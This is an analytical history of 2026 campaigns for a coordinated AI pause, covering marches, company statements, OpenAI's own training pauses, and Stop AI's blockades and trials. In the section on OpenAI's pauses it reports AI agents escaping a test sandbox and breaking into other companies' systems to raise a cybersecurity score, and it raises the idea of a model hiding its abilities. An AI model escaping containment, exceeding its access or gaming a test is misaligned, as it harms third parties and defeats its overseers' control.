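On 4 June, Anthropic came closer to the marchers' demand than Amodei had in Davos. In *When AI builds itself*, the company said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems, and that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help. It thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. If developers had systems for checking on one another, it said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

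Trazzi's campaign answered that expecting to pause is not the same as committing to it. That is true, and it matters because a company that only "expects" to pause can later decide not to without breaking its word. The rest of Anthropic's wording is easier to defend. It makes the pause depend on verification, as the campaign does, and in the large-gain case a company would be foolish to pause without it. A more serious worry is that Anthropic did not say who would decide whether the verification was good enough. If Anthropic decides, it can always avoid pausing by judging the checks inadequate.

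The second march was first planned for 27 June but took place on Saturday 11 July. A coalition of 13 groups walked from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out xAI. The organisers had expected about 200 people. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported "hundreds", and other counts ranged from just over 100 to about 400. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had told readers to expect about half the marchers to come from his own circle of people worried about AI risk and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. He thought a march like this had to draw on both.

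The demand had not changed since March, and the condition still covered every major developer, including those in China.

The novelist Robin Sloan joined the march because of this demand and would have stayed away from one against AI in general. His *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) describes a polite crowd "in the low hundreds" with a marching band, and praises the organisers for choosing an objective that companies "could conceivably" meet. Sloan argued that people would need decades to absorb the models that already existed, so a pause would still leave plenty to do. He also thought Anthropic's June statement had the spirit of the demand, with "a few extra clauses".

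Sloan's reasons show an advantage of the conditional demand over a moratorium or a ban. To support it, he did not have to believe that AI was likely to kill everyone, or that any one company should sacrifice itself. People who merely think AI development is moving too fast can support it too, as can employees who would never ask their own company to stop alone.

None of the three companies' chief executives is known to have made the promise after the march. On 5 August, less than a month after it, Hassabis, one of the men the marchers had named, told staff that he was moving from chief executive of DeepMind to a chairman role and handing day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu would report directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without taking Hassabis's title (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led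 to the unraveling*). Hassabis, who had said "I think so", therefore no longer ran the laboratory. Any chief executive's personal promise can lose its force in this way, so the campaign would do better to ask for one from the company as well.

### Rivals who refuse, and China

Many people doubt that the condition will be met. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown even without considering China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down" (in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In July, as other executives began to talk about slowing down, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor. Since the demand covers every major developer, a refusal by Meta alone would free the others from having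 to pause.

Anyone who is sure that the other companies won't pause can also make the promise for the sake of his reputation, which was Wright's complaint about Hassabis. But if the promise is so easy to make, an executive's refusal may mean that he would not want a pause even if every company joined, or that he fears someone might one day hold him to it. Governments could at least use a public list of who had promised and who had not to see which executives were resisting.

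A more respectable reason for keeping quiet is that companies may break competition law if they agree with competitors to restrict what they develop. Lawfare has examined this problem in connection with Anthropic's statement. A chief executive's lawyers might well advise against announcing the conditions under which the company would pause.

Executives' most common objection is competition from China. American companies and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give the lead to Chinese developers, whose downloadable models are catching up. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, or one confined to the West, but a much weaker one against the promise the marchers asked for, which would not take effect until China had stopped too. The main difficulty is that neither Amodei nor Altman can negotiate with the Chinese government. Even if all the executives made the promise,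 diplomats would still have to persuade China to stop.

Companies willing to pause would still have to agree on when a pause starts and ends. Anthropic said that a credible agreement must state what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier research proposal, addresses the first two points. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then analyse the danger and put precautions in place before anyone resumed.

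Under that scheme, companies would stop a particular kind of work after particular evidence of danger, so each pause would be narrower than the one the marchers wanted and would have a natural end. But the scheme relies on tests that detect the danger in time, so campaigners who think a superintelligence could hide its abilities have good reason to prefer a general halt. They haven't said what would end such a halt, however, and a chief executive might reasonably want to know that before agreeing to one.

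### OpenAI's own training pauses

While the campaign was asking for a joint pause, OpenAI paused some of its own work several times. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and according to Axios, he said it forced OpenAI to pause model training. Semafor reports more specifically that the company stopped training the model involved.

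On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From 20 September to 1 October the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

None of these was a conditional pause. OpenAI stopped because of safety concerns in its own laboratory, no other company had to join, and work resumed within weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's temporary slowdowns were "a good first step", but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and companies should use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

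The pauses weaken the common argument, made by executives and employees, that no company could stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI did so repeatedly and remained one of the leaders. A two-week pause is very different from a year-long one, and it doesn't show that a long unilateral pause would do a company as little harm. But a company that can stop for two weeks because of an escaped agent could presumably stop for two weeks while inviting its rivals to do the same.

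### The executives turn to government

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began asking governments to help control the pace of AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Amodei called for legal powers to block or deter dangerous releases, with mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The proposal covered the public release of finished models, so it would not necessarily have slowed the work inside the companies.

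On 29 July, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Protesters had been making the same case outside OpenAI's building since March.

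OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. In Washington that day, Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He also said he supported legislation to slow development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). On 9 September OpenAI made a broader call for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. The company's chief global affairs officer promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

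In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

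1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
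3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and work out how to verify them.

Amodei's evaluators would help verify the conditional pause. People working inside a company are much more likely than outside inspectors to notice a secret training run, so cheating would be riskier. But he was not proposing a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and said that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

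"Dario is right," Musk wrote on X. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said he would commit to similar outside oversight. These are the clearest statements either man is known to have made on slowing down together, but neither mentions a pause. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen".

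Others did not want Amodei to decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His suspicion is fair, because slowing everyone down tends to suit whoever is already ahead. It also applies to the marchers' original demand, which would let a few chief executives decide whether to pause, and presumably on what terms, without giving the public a say.

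### City Hall and the national walkout

Stop the AI Race responded to Amodei's essay within days. It noted that he and Altman had asked for government intervention and that the federal government had not acted, so it turned to local authorities. On Thursday 17 September it called a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco City Hall. The organisers wanted the mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city, and they invited the companies' employees to join them.

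The march fell on the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference, as *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) had noted in advance. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen protesters that morning, far fewer than in July. The organisers had described the march as a rapid-response protest, and it took place on a working day.

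This demand fitted badly with the campaign's earlier reasoning. In March, Stop the AI Race had insisted that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action". A pause imposed by San Francisco would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's laboratories in London and Mountain View or any developer in China. The two companies could also avoid it by training their models elsewhere. The march made some sense as a way of embarrassing the federal government, but as a plan for a pause it had all the problems that the conditional promise was meant to avoid.

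On Tuesday 20 October, the campaign joined a much larger effort aimed at Congress. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions, had launched in August and organised that day's walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office, with signs including "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was among the speakers there.

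Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, which is a climate group, and Krueger's organisation, Evitable. Most are not known for worrying about extinction. They wanted a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI, and Irreplaceable said that the people should determine AI's future, "not big tech CEOs".

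That answers Karpf's objection, because elected politicians would make the decision. But the slogan omits the condition that made the marchers' demand easy to defend. If Congress froze American development without an agreement with other countries, the argument about China would fully apply. A coalition this broad may find it easier to agree on a freeze than on the details of verification, and Congress could still write the condition into law.

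Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November, the month Stop AI blockaded Anthropic. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei said that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

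But Amodei rejected a pause more firmly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would largely disappear if China also stopped, as the marchers' condition requires. The other two would apply even if every developer were ready to pause, which makes the essay hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to join a verified pause. Amodei added that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", a unilateral promise much like the ones Anthropic had removed from its safety policy in February.

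## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the trials

Executives could agree to the marchers' conditional pause and lose very little, but Stop AI wanted OpenAI to shut down and governments to ban AGI permanently. From September 2024 its members blocked OpenAI's road and doors and waited for the police. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail that August.

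### Why Stop AI courted arrest

In December 2025 KQED described Stop AI as mostly a small group of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had moved from Seattle to start it, and Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She got involved after going to presentations where, she said, she learned that "the existence of every human life on Earth" was at stake.

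A group that size is too small to hold a large march, but it can block a door, and reporters are more likely to write about an arrest than a leaflet. Reichstadter said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Members also described them as a way to physically stop the work. In February 2025, Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would put their bodies on the line to keep OpenAI from building AGI.

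The three defendants also wanted a trial, to publicise their cause rather than to prove their innocence. They readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI. Stop AI said that for the first time in history "a jury of normal people" would have to consider whether AI might wipe out humanity. Witnesses in court testify under oath, and the other side has to respond. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could ignore the hunger strikers outside their offices, but a chief executive who is subpoenaed to appear as a witness needs a judge's help to get out of it.

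### The blockades of 2024

Stop AI's notice for its members' first scheduled trial lists three blockades. On 12 September 2024, they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Kirchner and Reichstadter were the defendants. It is unclear how many people took part or how many were arrested.

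Levy's November 2025 local radio report, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, describes three members chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year" to stop employees from going to work. This may refer to one of the 2024 blockades, or it may be a confused account of the February 2025 blockade, when protesters chained the doors but not themselves.

All three blockades took place on working days, so they probably obstructed at least some staff. But a blocked entrance delays people for an hour or two, and the researchers could presumably have worked from home, so the blockades can have had almost no direct effect on the pace of AI development.

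The two men were due in court on 6 January 2025. Stop AI expected a postponement to late January and invited supporters to attend. Its events page shows five attendees. The case had not yet gone to trial when the group returned to OpenAI.

### The chained doors of 22 February 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, Reichstadter chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's Third Street headquarters, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of them. "What's going on in this business is not a legitimate business," Reichstadter said. The group had announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest.

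OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. According to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, the SF District Attorney's press release about the later trial, officers told them they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. Fox 11 Los Angeles, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests. There is no reliable figure for the size of the crowd.

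Some of the protesters also called for a further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. The demand was an odd addition to a protest about extinction, and it made the group easier to dismiss.

KQED noted that OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the protesters had locked the doors of a building that hardly anyone was trying to enter. This made the action safer and less annoying for staff, but it weakened the protesters' claim that they were preventing something, a claim that became important in court.

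### OpenAI's response and the subpoena to Altman

OpenAI left the police and the courts to deal with Stop AI. A judge barred Reichstadter from the company's premises, so he could be jailed for returning rather than just cited again. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's requests for comment, and it had not commented on the February protest when Fox 11 reported it. It is not known to have answered the group's demand that it shut down. Staying silent was probably sensible, since the group wanted a public argument with OpenAI about human extinction.

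In November 2025 a member of the Stop AI activists' defence team served Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial. Altman was on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco at the time, with Steve Kerr, the head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. Reichstadter said he wanted Altman to confirm under oath that "he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

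Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria E. Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. The court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn said her legal team hoped to issue the subpoena again, but there is no sign that Altman ever testified.

Altman's testimony might not have helped the defence much. His statements about the risks were already well known, including the one Kaufmyn liked to cite, that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". On the stand he would surely have added that he thought OpenAI could avoid that outcome. But his appearance would have drawn many reporters, which was a large part of why Stop AI wanted him there.

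At the November hearing Evangelista also issued an arrest warrant for Kirchner, who had not turned up and has since disappeared. She postponed the trial to 5 December. On 3 December Reichstadter wrote on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him there the next day for allegedly violating the order to stay away, and he was still in the county jail without bond on 5 December. By then the court had moved the trial again, to 29 January 2026.

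Reichstadter's timing was poor. He had allegedly defied a judge to do the same thing again just before he was due to ask a jury to accept that he broke the law only because he had no other choice.

### The necessity defence

The activists' legal argument was the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. A typical example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Stop AI planned to use this defence from the beginning. Its notice for the first trial date says the blockades were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

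California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, sets out what a defendant has to show:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her actions did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
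5. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency herself.

The instruction treats the two halves of the fourth point as separate requirements. Stop AI clearly meets the last one. The defendant has to prove that the others are more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than the one prosecutors must meet. If she has too little evidence on any point, the judge can stop the jury from considering the defence.

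The district attorney's press release does not discuss necessity, but it stresses several facts that prosecutors could use against the defence.

The activists argued that there was an emergency because AI might kill everyone soon. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". This defence is meant for emergencies such as fires and blizzards, and even one year is a long time by that standard. Reichstadter made a better argument, comparing humanity to someone being pushed towards the edge of a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". If people could lose control of AI long before anyone died, the last chance to act might come years before the harm.

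That is a serious point about AI, and much the same reason PauseAI wants to halt development before the danger is obvious. But uncertainty about where the edge is does not show that it was close on 22 February 2025. If a court accepted uncertainty as proof of an emergency, it would have to do so on any day, for anyone who feared a large enough disaster.

The second requirement, that there be no legal alternative, was the hardest for Stop AI to meet. The police had offered to let the activists protest on the pavement a few feet away, and PauseAI had been holding lawful protests at the same company since 2023. The activists could answer that lawful protest was not an adequate alternative because it had not worked, since OpenAI was still trying to build AGI. David Krueger described their predicament before Kaufmyn's trial, saying that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and expected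 everyone to lie down and take it.

Judges have generally been unsympathetic to this kind of answer. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeals court ruled that people who break one law to protest against something else can never use the necessity defence, partly because they can always try to persuade Congress. That ruling does not bind California's courts. Stop AI could also argue that its case was different because it had tried to stop the dangerous work directly, at the place where people were doing it.

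This would have been a fair reply for the weekday blockades of 2024, but it works badly for a Saturday, when the office was closed. Chaining the doors then could reduce the risk from AI only by attracting attention and changing people's minds, which the protesters could have tried to do from the pavement. They might have had less success because fewer reporters would have come, but the law does not allow people to trespass to get more publicity.

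On the third point, the instruction compares the danger a defendant created with the danger she avoided. Reports of the protest mention no injuries, and the police removed the chain with a cutter. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained door could be dangerous in a fire, but her office's account does not describe anyone inside the building or any actual danger. A blocked door is minor compared with human extinction, but if the blockade made extinction no less likely, it avoided nothing, and even a small danger would be too much.

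Few people could doubt that Kaufmyn and Reichstadter were sincere in their beliefs. Reichstadter had gone 30 days without food outside Anthropic, and Kaufmyn said she was willing to go to jail. Their fear also had respectable support. Stop AI's members often cited Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A jury could well have found the fear reasonable. But it would also have had to decide that a reasonable person would think it necessary to chain that door on that Saturday, which Hinton's estimate does not show.

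The defence was therefore weak even if Stop AI was right about the dangers of AI. Its best evidence was about those dangers, but its most serious problems were with how much the blockade could do to reduce them.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, after the group had spent more than a year trying to get in front of a jury. An hour before she was due in court, about 20 supporters, most wearing red, joined her on the steps of City Hall for a press conference. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn said the court had notified her only the previous Thursday that she had to appear, which left little time to find an audience.

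Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn thought the trial would probably take ten days if the judge allowed that defense, and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed she might get about 30 days.

It is unclear whether the judge, Michael Begert, let the jurors consider the defence. They did hear from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about advanced AI for years. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes him as an expert witness and quotes Kaufmyn's surprise that the jury convicted her despite his testimony. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("The first in the world"), says the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors considered the argument and rejected it.

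Neither report settles the question. A judge can hear an expert and still decide that the evidence is too weak to put the defence to the jury. The sentence in the Israeli report may be a journalist's summary of the verdict rather than an account of what Begert told the jurors. Russell's appearance at least suggests that Begert thought the danger of AI had some relevance to a trespassing case.

Russell was also an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company. The judge in that case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was less willing to hear about extinction and limited what he could say about catastrophic scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. When Musk's lawyer complained, she replied that Russell could "testify to the risks I've found credible". The difference makes sense because Musk's case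 was about a company's obligations to its founding mission, while Kaufmyn was trying to prove that she had acted to prevent a catastrophe.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours:

1. Interfering with a business.
2. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business.
3. Unlawful assembly.
4. Refusing to disperse at a riot.

The last of these convictions does not mean that anyone rioted, because the California law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave.

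Mishaan said that Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", a reference to the constitutional right to free speech. Begert may have been thinking of an exception in the law creating this offence, which exempts constitutionally protected activity. Headlines about four convictions accurately describe the verdict, but apparently only three convictions remained after the dismissal.

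### Seven days in jail

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had to serve only seven, because each day served counted as two. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

Kaufmyn, by then 69, surrendered on Friday 14 August 2026. She seems to be the first person sentenced to jail for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for one, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same county's jail while waiting for trial. Her supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to The Guardian's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*.

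The comparison to Rosa Parks flatters Kaufmyn. Parks broke the segregation law she was protesting, and anyone who saw it enforced could see the injustice. Kaufmyn did not object to trespass law and broke it to draw attention to OpenAI, so a bystander who watched her arrest would still have needed someone to explain what was wrong with the company.

Max Tegmark complained that a 69-year-old woman had gone to jail for a nonviolent protest while the chief executives of AI companies, who say that their products may cause human extinction, had not. Holdo (2026) quotes him approvingly in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* Holdo, who has written a book defending disruptive protest, adds that many people feel Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing. Tegmark's complaint is mainly an argument for laws that would apply to the executives, because building a frontier model was not a crime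 and a jury in a trespassing case could not make it one.

Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and asked the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. San Francisco did not jail Kaufmyn for her opinions, which the police had told her she could go on expressing a few feet away. It is fairer to ask whether a week in jail was too much for sitting in front of a chained door. The sentence was far below the maximum and less than she had expected, but she had hurt nobody, and community service alone would have shown just as well that trespassing is punished.

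Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans" and that Stop AI was turning from the companies to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once come to her divorce party. PauseAI had been saying since 2023 that only governments could impose a pause. Turning to elected officials fit awkwardly with the argument Kaufmyn had intended to make at trial, that she had no adequate legal alternative. She would probably say that she had never had much faith in politicians and was running out of other options.

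The cases of her co-defendants are less clear. Kirchner still had a warrant out for his arrest when he was last mentioned in connection with the case. Reichstadter spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, so he was free by the time her trial began, but it is unknown whether his own case over the OpenAI protests has ended, or how. The outcome of the charges from the three blockades of 2024 is also unknown.

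### The arrests at OpenAI's Washington office

Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, police in Washington arrested 13 people at an OpenAI office during a protest that Stop AI did not organise. The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, the climate group that later helped with the October walkout, and QuitGPT, the campaign to boycott ChatGPT.

On Monday 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the building that houses "The Workshop", a new lobbying office that, according to Common Dreams, is a few blocks from the White House. They unrolled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police cleared the lobby after two hours and arrested 13 of the activists for unlawful entry.

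The students were protesting about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in elections. Their protest was one of many that month, in more than 20 states, urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". They used the same tactic as Stop AI, with several times as many arrests as at the chained doors, but they were not asking OpenAI to close or warning that AI would kill everyone. Their target also suited their complaint better, since people who think OpenAI is buying politicians have an obvious reason to occupy the office where it lobbies them.

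### Anthropic's stock market debut

Stop AI had turned its attention to City Hall, but its members soon returned to company offices. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. More than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters on Howard Street.

KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes protesters whose worries ranged from an AI financial bubble to laboratories using powerful models they can't control to do their research. Krueger spoke, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", also attended. Coxon's presence helped the protesters because a former employee is much harder to dismiss as someone who doesn't understand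 the technology.

By 2:30 p.m. most of the crowd had left. Police had at least four protesters, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the lobby doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). As officers dragged one protester away, those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" The police then lined up in front of the entrance while Stop AI's supporters walked around the building with signs.

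Anthropic had warned in its paperwork for the share sale that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pho treats this as part of the company's sales pitch, which seems a little cynical, since companies selling shares have to tell investors about serious risks, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The warning is still useful to protesters because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, whereas Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction as an individual and at no legal risk.

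Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building its own successors. This is a narrower demand than Stop AI's usual one. Anthropic could conceivably accept it without closing, because a company that gave up recursive self-improvement could still sell chatbots, hire researchers and train new models.

It was also surprisingly close to the legal speed limits Amodei had proposed that month. The protesters wanted to prohibit the process, while Amodei wanted to control its pace, but both thought companies should not be free to let it continue without restriction.

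It is hard to say where recursive self-improvement starts. If it means any use of AI to improve AI, Anthropic was already doing it, since Claude wrote most of its new code, and a ban would force the company to change how nearly all its engineers work. If it means an AI that builds its successor with no human help, a ban would prohibit nothing Anthropic admitted to doing, and the company could automate almost all of the work without violating it. A workable ban would have to specify how much of the work people must do themselves, and the demand as reported does not.

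Police also made arrests at a separate protest in New York that day. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least four people tried to block the front door of the Nasdaq exchange's site in Times Square. A group called Stop Funding Billionaires publicised the protest, and one of its activists also belonged to New York Communities for Change. The protesters worried that pension funds would buy Anthropic's shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses if the price collapsed. They also objected to the use of AI in surveillance and war. One of those arrested called for a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no government bailout for the industry.

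In San Francisco, a police lieutenant told Pho that the four people arrested at Anthropic would each be released with a ticket and a court date. This was a milder outcome for Reichstadter than in December 2025, when he was jailed after returning to OpenAI against a judge's order.

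## Threats, violence and the protest groups

Stop AI's blockades broke the law, but the group insisted they were nonviolent, and nobody reported an injury. In November 2025 one of its founders allegedly abandoned nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Five months later a man who had visited the online forums of both Stop AI and PauseAI allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home.

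### Kirchner's disappearance and the OpenAI lockdown

Members of Stop AI say the trouble began on Sunday 16 November 2025, when Sam Kirchner fell out with them over the wording of material for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner. Hall says Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn did not see this but went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next day but told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

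Kirchner is not known to have given his own account, and no court has ruled on the alleged assault.

Stop AI expelled him and called the police to say it was worried about what he might do, but nothing came of that first call. The group was still in contact with him on Thursday evening. Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a hearing in the blockade case. His colleagues found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone inside and his bicycle gone.

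The police, OpenAI and Stop AI described the threat differently. Goldman reported that callers told the police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, police said over the radio that he might have bought weapons, and later warned that he could be armed and dangerous. OpenAI told its staff that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and kept them indoors. Later a senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Stop AI said the next day that Hall had feared Kirchner might get a weapon, but that the group had not believed he had one and knew of no specific threat.

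These accounts are probably not independent. Kirchner's associates made several emergency calls about him, and Stop AI also warned the companies' security teams, so the police and OpenAI may have been passing on fears that started inside the group. The accounts still conflict, because the callers described a threat to murder people and Stop AI said it was unaware of any specific threat. One member may have heard something that the group's statement left out, or a worry may have turned into a threat as people repeated it. There is no public evidence that Kirchner bought a weapon or set out to attack anyone.

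He was still missing in mid-April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the two groups, and he is not known to have reappeared since. In the weeks after he vanished, Kaufmyn suspected he was camping somewhere. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote, "I hope he's alive."

Stop AI behaved fairly responsibly. It reported its co-founder, Kirchner, to the police, warned the people he might hurt and named him in public. Even City Journal, which thought the group's ideas gave Kirchner a moral reason for violence, credited the group with raising the alarm. But Stop AI ended its public statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". That wording was strange because hundreds of OpenAI employees had been told to hide their badges the day before.

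### PauseAI US's rules for its protests

PauseAI US responded to the lockdown by condemning threats of violence and describing its precautions. It plans protests with the authorities and any security staff at the site. Organisers check signs and sometimes reject them for words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood. They also ban exaggeration and figures of speech that could sound like a threat. One volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the pavement. The wider PauseAI network counts property damage as violence.

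PauseAI US also said in the statement that it had worked with Kirchner on the protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024, when he was running No AGI. It said that it had done most of the organising and that the event had followed its usual rules. It also said that it had never worked with Stop AI.

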